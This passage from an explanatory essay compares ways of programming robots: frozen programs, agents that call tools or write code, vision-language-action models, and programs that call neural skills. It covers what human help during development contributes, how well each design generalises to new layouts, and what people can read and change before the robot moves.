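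Practice can't be the whole explanation, though. Jia and colleagues tested ASPIRE, a system that refines a program in simulation and then on the real robot before freezing it. Its program for building a small pyramid of blocks succeeded in 25 of 25 simulated trials but only 1 of 10 real ones. Their own agent, which kept making decisions during the task, succeeded in 10 of 10. They placed the objects at random within the robot's reach in every trial, whereas the *ACE-CaP-0* team leaves reuse under new conditions to later work. The *ACE-CaP-0* programs also benefited from human demonstrations. Nobody has yet run the two kinds of frozen program on the same tasks, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

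### What words leave out

The *ACE-CaP-0* team used the charger to study what kind of help an agent needs. Each row below is a single development run, followed by 30 real trials of the program it produced:

| Help during development | Success | Hours of development |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice, on request | 60% | 5.9 |
| Written advice and video of a person's hands, on request | 73.3% | 3.8 |
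| Written advice and guided robot motion, on request | 86.7% | 3.7 |
| Written advice and guided robot motion, all at the start | 53.3% | 7.2 |
| Written advice, guided robot motion and a simulator, on request | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guided robot motion at the start, then practice only in a simulator | 0% | 3.5 |

In guided robot motion, a person holds the robot's arms and moves them through the task while the robot records video, the path of its arms and the joint angles at important moments. Written advice can describe lining the plug up with the socket and pushing down, but the recording provides the joint angles at which this particular arm has the plug lined up. A video of human hands falls between the two, because it shows the order of the actions but the agent must work out how to do with a gripper what the person did with fingers.

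The fourth row is a good reason not to treat the 27-percentage-point difference in the first three rows as a measure of tacit knowledge, the part that words do not carry. The agent in that row had the same kinds of help as the one that reached 86.7%, but received all of it at the start, and its program did worse than the one developed from written advice alone. Either the timing of help matters more than its content, or results vary a lot between development runs. With only one run per row, it is impossible to tell which, because the thirty trials measure how reliable one program is, not how reliably a method produces good programs.

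The study does support the narrower point that a program can exist for a motor skill even when the performer cannot say how she does it. Whatever the agent learned from the guided motion ended up in its program as positions, angles and an order of steps. The person who moved the arms could hardly have dictated those angles, but the robot could record them and the agent could write them down. The baker's twist in the bread machine was a similar case.

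Some of the missing knowledge wasn't tacit. The program in the last row could not even grasp the plug, probably because the simulated depth camera worked at close range, where the real one has blind spots. A sentence in the written advice could have warned the agent about the blind spots.

### Vision-language-action models

The main alternative to a program is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, a well-known example, learned from 970,000 recordings of robots at work. Such a model needs no list of functions and can learn movements that nobody has described, but it stores its facts, procedures and skills all in the same weights.

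An object's position is a fact, and early models of this kind had memorised it. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), testers moved the objects in a standard set of simulated tasks. The models OpenVLA and π0 still reached for the place where the object had been during training, like the soup robot that walks to number 3 whatever the store lists. Their success rate dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units away from that place. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position, and that models tended to ignore their instructions altogether.

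Newer models cope better on at least some tests. The success rate of π0.5, the successor to π0, fell from 96.9% to 86.0% when testers changed the layout and to 72.0% when they changed the camera. Fu and colleagues used a harsher test in which objects swapped places, and π0.5 succeeded only 17% to 38% of the time. Their own program-writing agent did no better, at 12% to 26%. When the instruction named a different object, the agent succeeded 14% to 18% of the time and π0.5 at most 1%. On RoboDojo, the set of tasks that URAI used, Ge and colleagues report that the typical neural policy keeps only 12% to 16% of its success rate when layouts are random. GPT-6 Astra, which chooses actions through a set of tools, keeps 87%.

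In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can separate a skill from the object they learned it on. They trained three models to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres, then told them to rotate the banana. Two of the models, π0.5 and OTTER, usually went to the banana but moved it back instead of rotating it.

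Over four experiments like this, π0.5 scored 38.2% and OTTER 30.6%. These scores overstate how well both models did the tasks, because one of the three points in each trial was for touching the right object. A model that always touched the banana but never rotated it would score 33.3%.

The third model, w²VLA, scored 91.7%. It receives the object's name and the skill's name separately. A network with fixed weights compares the object's name with each patch of the image and marks where the object is. The part that controls the arm gets this location first and the skill second. During training, the researchers hid the detailed image features half the time so that the model could not predict the skill from the object's appearance. In one experiment, skipping this masking step cut the score for new combinations from 94.4% to 58.3%, and reversing the order of location and skill cut it to 55.6%.

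The separation also has drawbacks. When the researchers replaced the objects with ones the model had never handled, it always attempted the right skill but sometimes failed because the new object had a different shape. Lifting a bottle takes a slightly different movement from lifting a mug, which supports the earlier suspicion that a good grip depends on facts about the object. Moving the camera caused a much larger drop, from 88.6% to 9.8% success on another set of tasks. The model had learned how places in the image correspond to movements of the arm, and this correspondence changes when the camera moves. If a program converted pixels into positions with a formula, an engineer would only have to measure the camera's new position.

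### Programs that call a neural skill

A designer can also keep the neural skill and put it inside a program. *Harness VLA* (2026) describes a robot simulation in which a frozen vision-language-action model is in the same library as ordinary controllers. An agent picks an entry from the library and sends a short structured request. The skill runs until it meets its own stopping condition, and then the agent gets a new image and picks again.

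Tsagkas and colleagues show that the top layer of such a system can be easy to read. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a list of w²VLA's skills, a picture of a cluttered table and a request to put the produce on a blue plate and empty a mug into a bowl. Gemini returned eight commands, each with one skill and one object, such as picking up the carrot or pouring into the black bowl. Because the list of skills is fixed, a program can reject a misspelt or invented skill before the robot moves.

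This arrangement looks natural for the soup robot. The address is a triple, the order of steps is a list, and gripping the cup is a call to a network. The owner can change when the lid is fitted, or swap in a better gripping network, without changing anything else. If the network squeezes paper cups too hard, the program can only work around the problem, such as by calling a different skill for paper cups.

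### What people can read and change

The designs differ in when there is something to read as well as how much:

| Design | What people can read before the robot starts | What they can change without retraining | What they cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen program | The whole procedure and its numbers | Any step or number | The perception networks |
| Agent that calls written tools | Each tool, but not the order of calls | The tools and the agent's instructions | How the agent chooses |
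| Agent that writes code as it works | The task description and notes from earlier runs | The description and the notes | How the agent chooses, and code it has not yet written |
| Vision-language-action model | The instruction | The instruction | Nearly everything else |
| Program that calls a neural skill | The procedure and the names of the skills | The order, the objects and which skill to call | How the skill moves the arm |

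The agents that recovered best from mistakes are also the hardest to check beforehand. URAI's 56% came from choices that an execution agent made during each episode, which a reviewer could read only afterwards. A reviewer can read a frozen program line by line before it runs, and *ACE-CaP-0* suggests that freezing the program may reduce reliability only slightly if the agent has practised enough on the real robot.

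Practice can also turn one kind of system into the other. Jia and colleagues had their agent save notes after each run, including grasp settings that had worked, corrections and reusable programs. The average time to build the pyramid fell by 17.8% between the first version of these notes and the fifth. Notes saved by GPT-6 Astra also helped a weaker model succeed more often. An owner could let an agent improvise for a week, then read its notes, correct them and freeze them.

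People may be able to read these programs without understanding them. *ACE-CaP-0* describes the logic of its programs as open to inspection and revision, but reports no test in which a person read a program and predicted what an edit would do. Many of the numbers in such a program come from recorded arm positions, so a reader can see a joint angle and change it, but will seldom know why the original value was right.

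### Speed and force

The real robots in these studies worked slowly. The frozen programs took one to two minutes to do what a person does in seconds. Some movements were fast, since throwing needs a swing and a well-timed release, but the robot could plan these beforehand and did not have to react to anything while moving.

Catching a cup is harder, because one that slips off a table 0.9 metres high reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds. Naouali and colleagues' model typically took 18.8 seconds to rewrite its code, so it could help only with cleaning up afterwards. URAI's local controller sends about 50 positions a second on the real robot, enough for some 21 commands during the fall. Simple controllers also choose their actions very quickly, so a program written in advance could in principle react in time if its perception were just as quick. None of these studies had a real robot catch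 anything or steady a load that someone had knocked.

Robots in the tests pushed plugs into sockets, unscrewed caps and pinched cloth, but none of the real-robot trials scored how much force a robot used. URAI's robot controls only the position of its arms, not how hard they press. Liang and colleagues had Codex write a controller that governs how an arm gives way under a push, but they did not measure how well it worked on a real task. Researchers have tested liquids almost as little. With URAI's tools, the four agents poured liquid into a cup in 7 of 20 simulated episodes. In the pouring task on the real robot, GPT-6 Astra poured blocks, not liquid. Nobody has yet tried the soup robot's job, which is to hold a soft paper cup firmly enough not to drop it, gently enough not to crush it, and level enough to cross a road without spilling.
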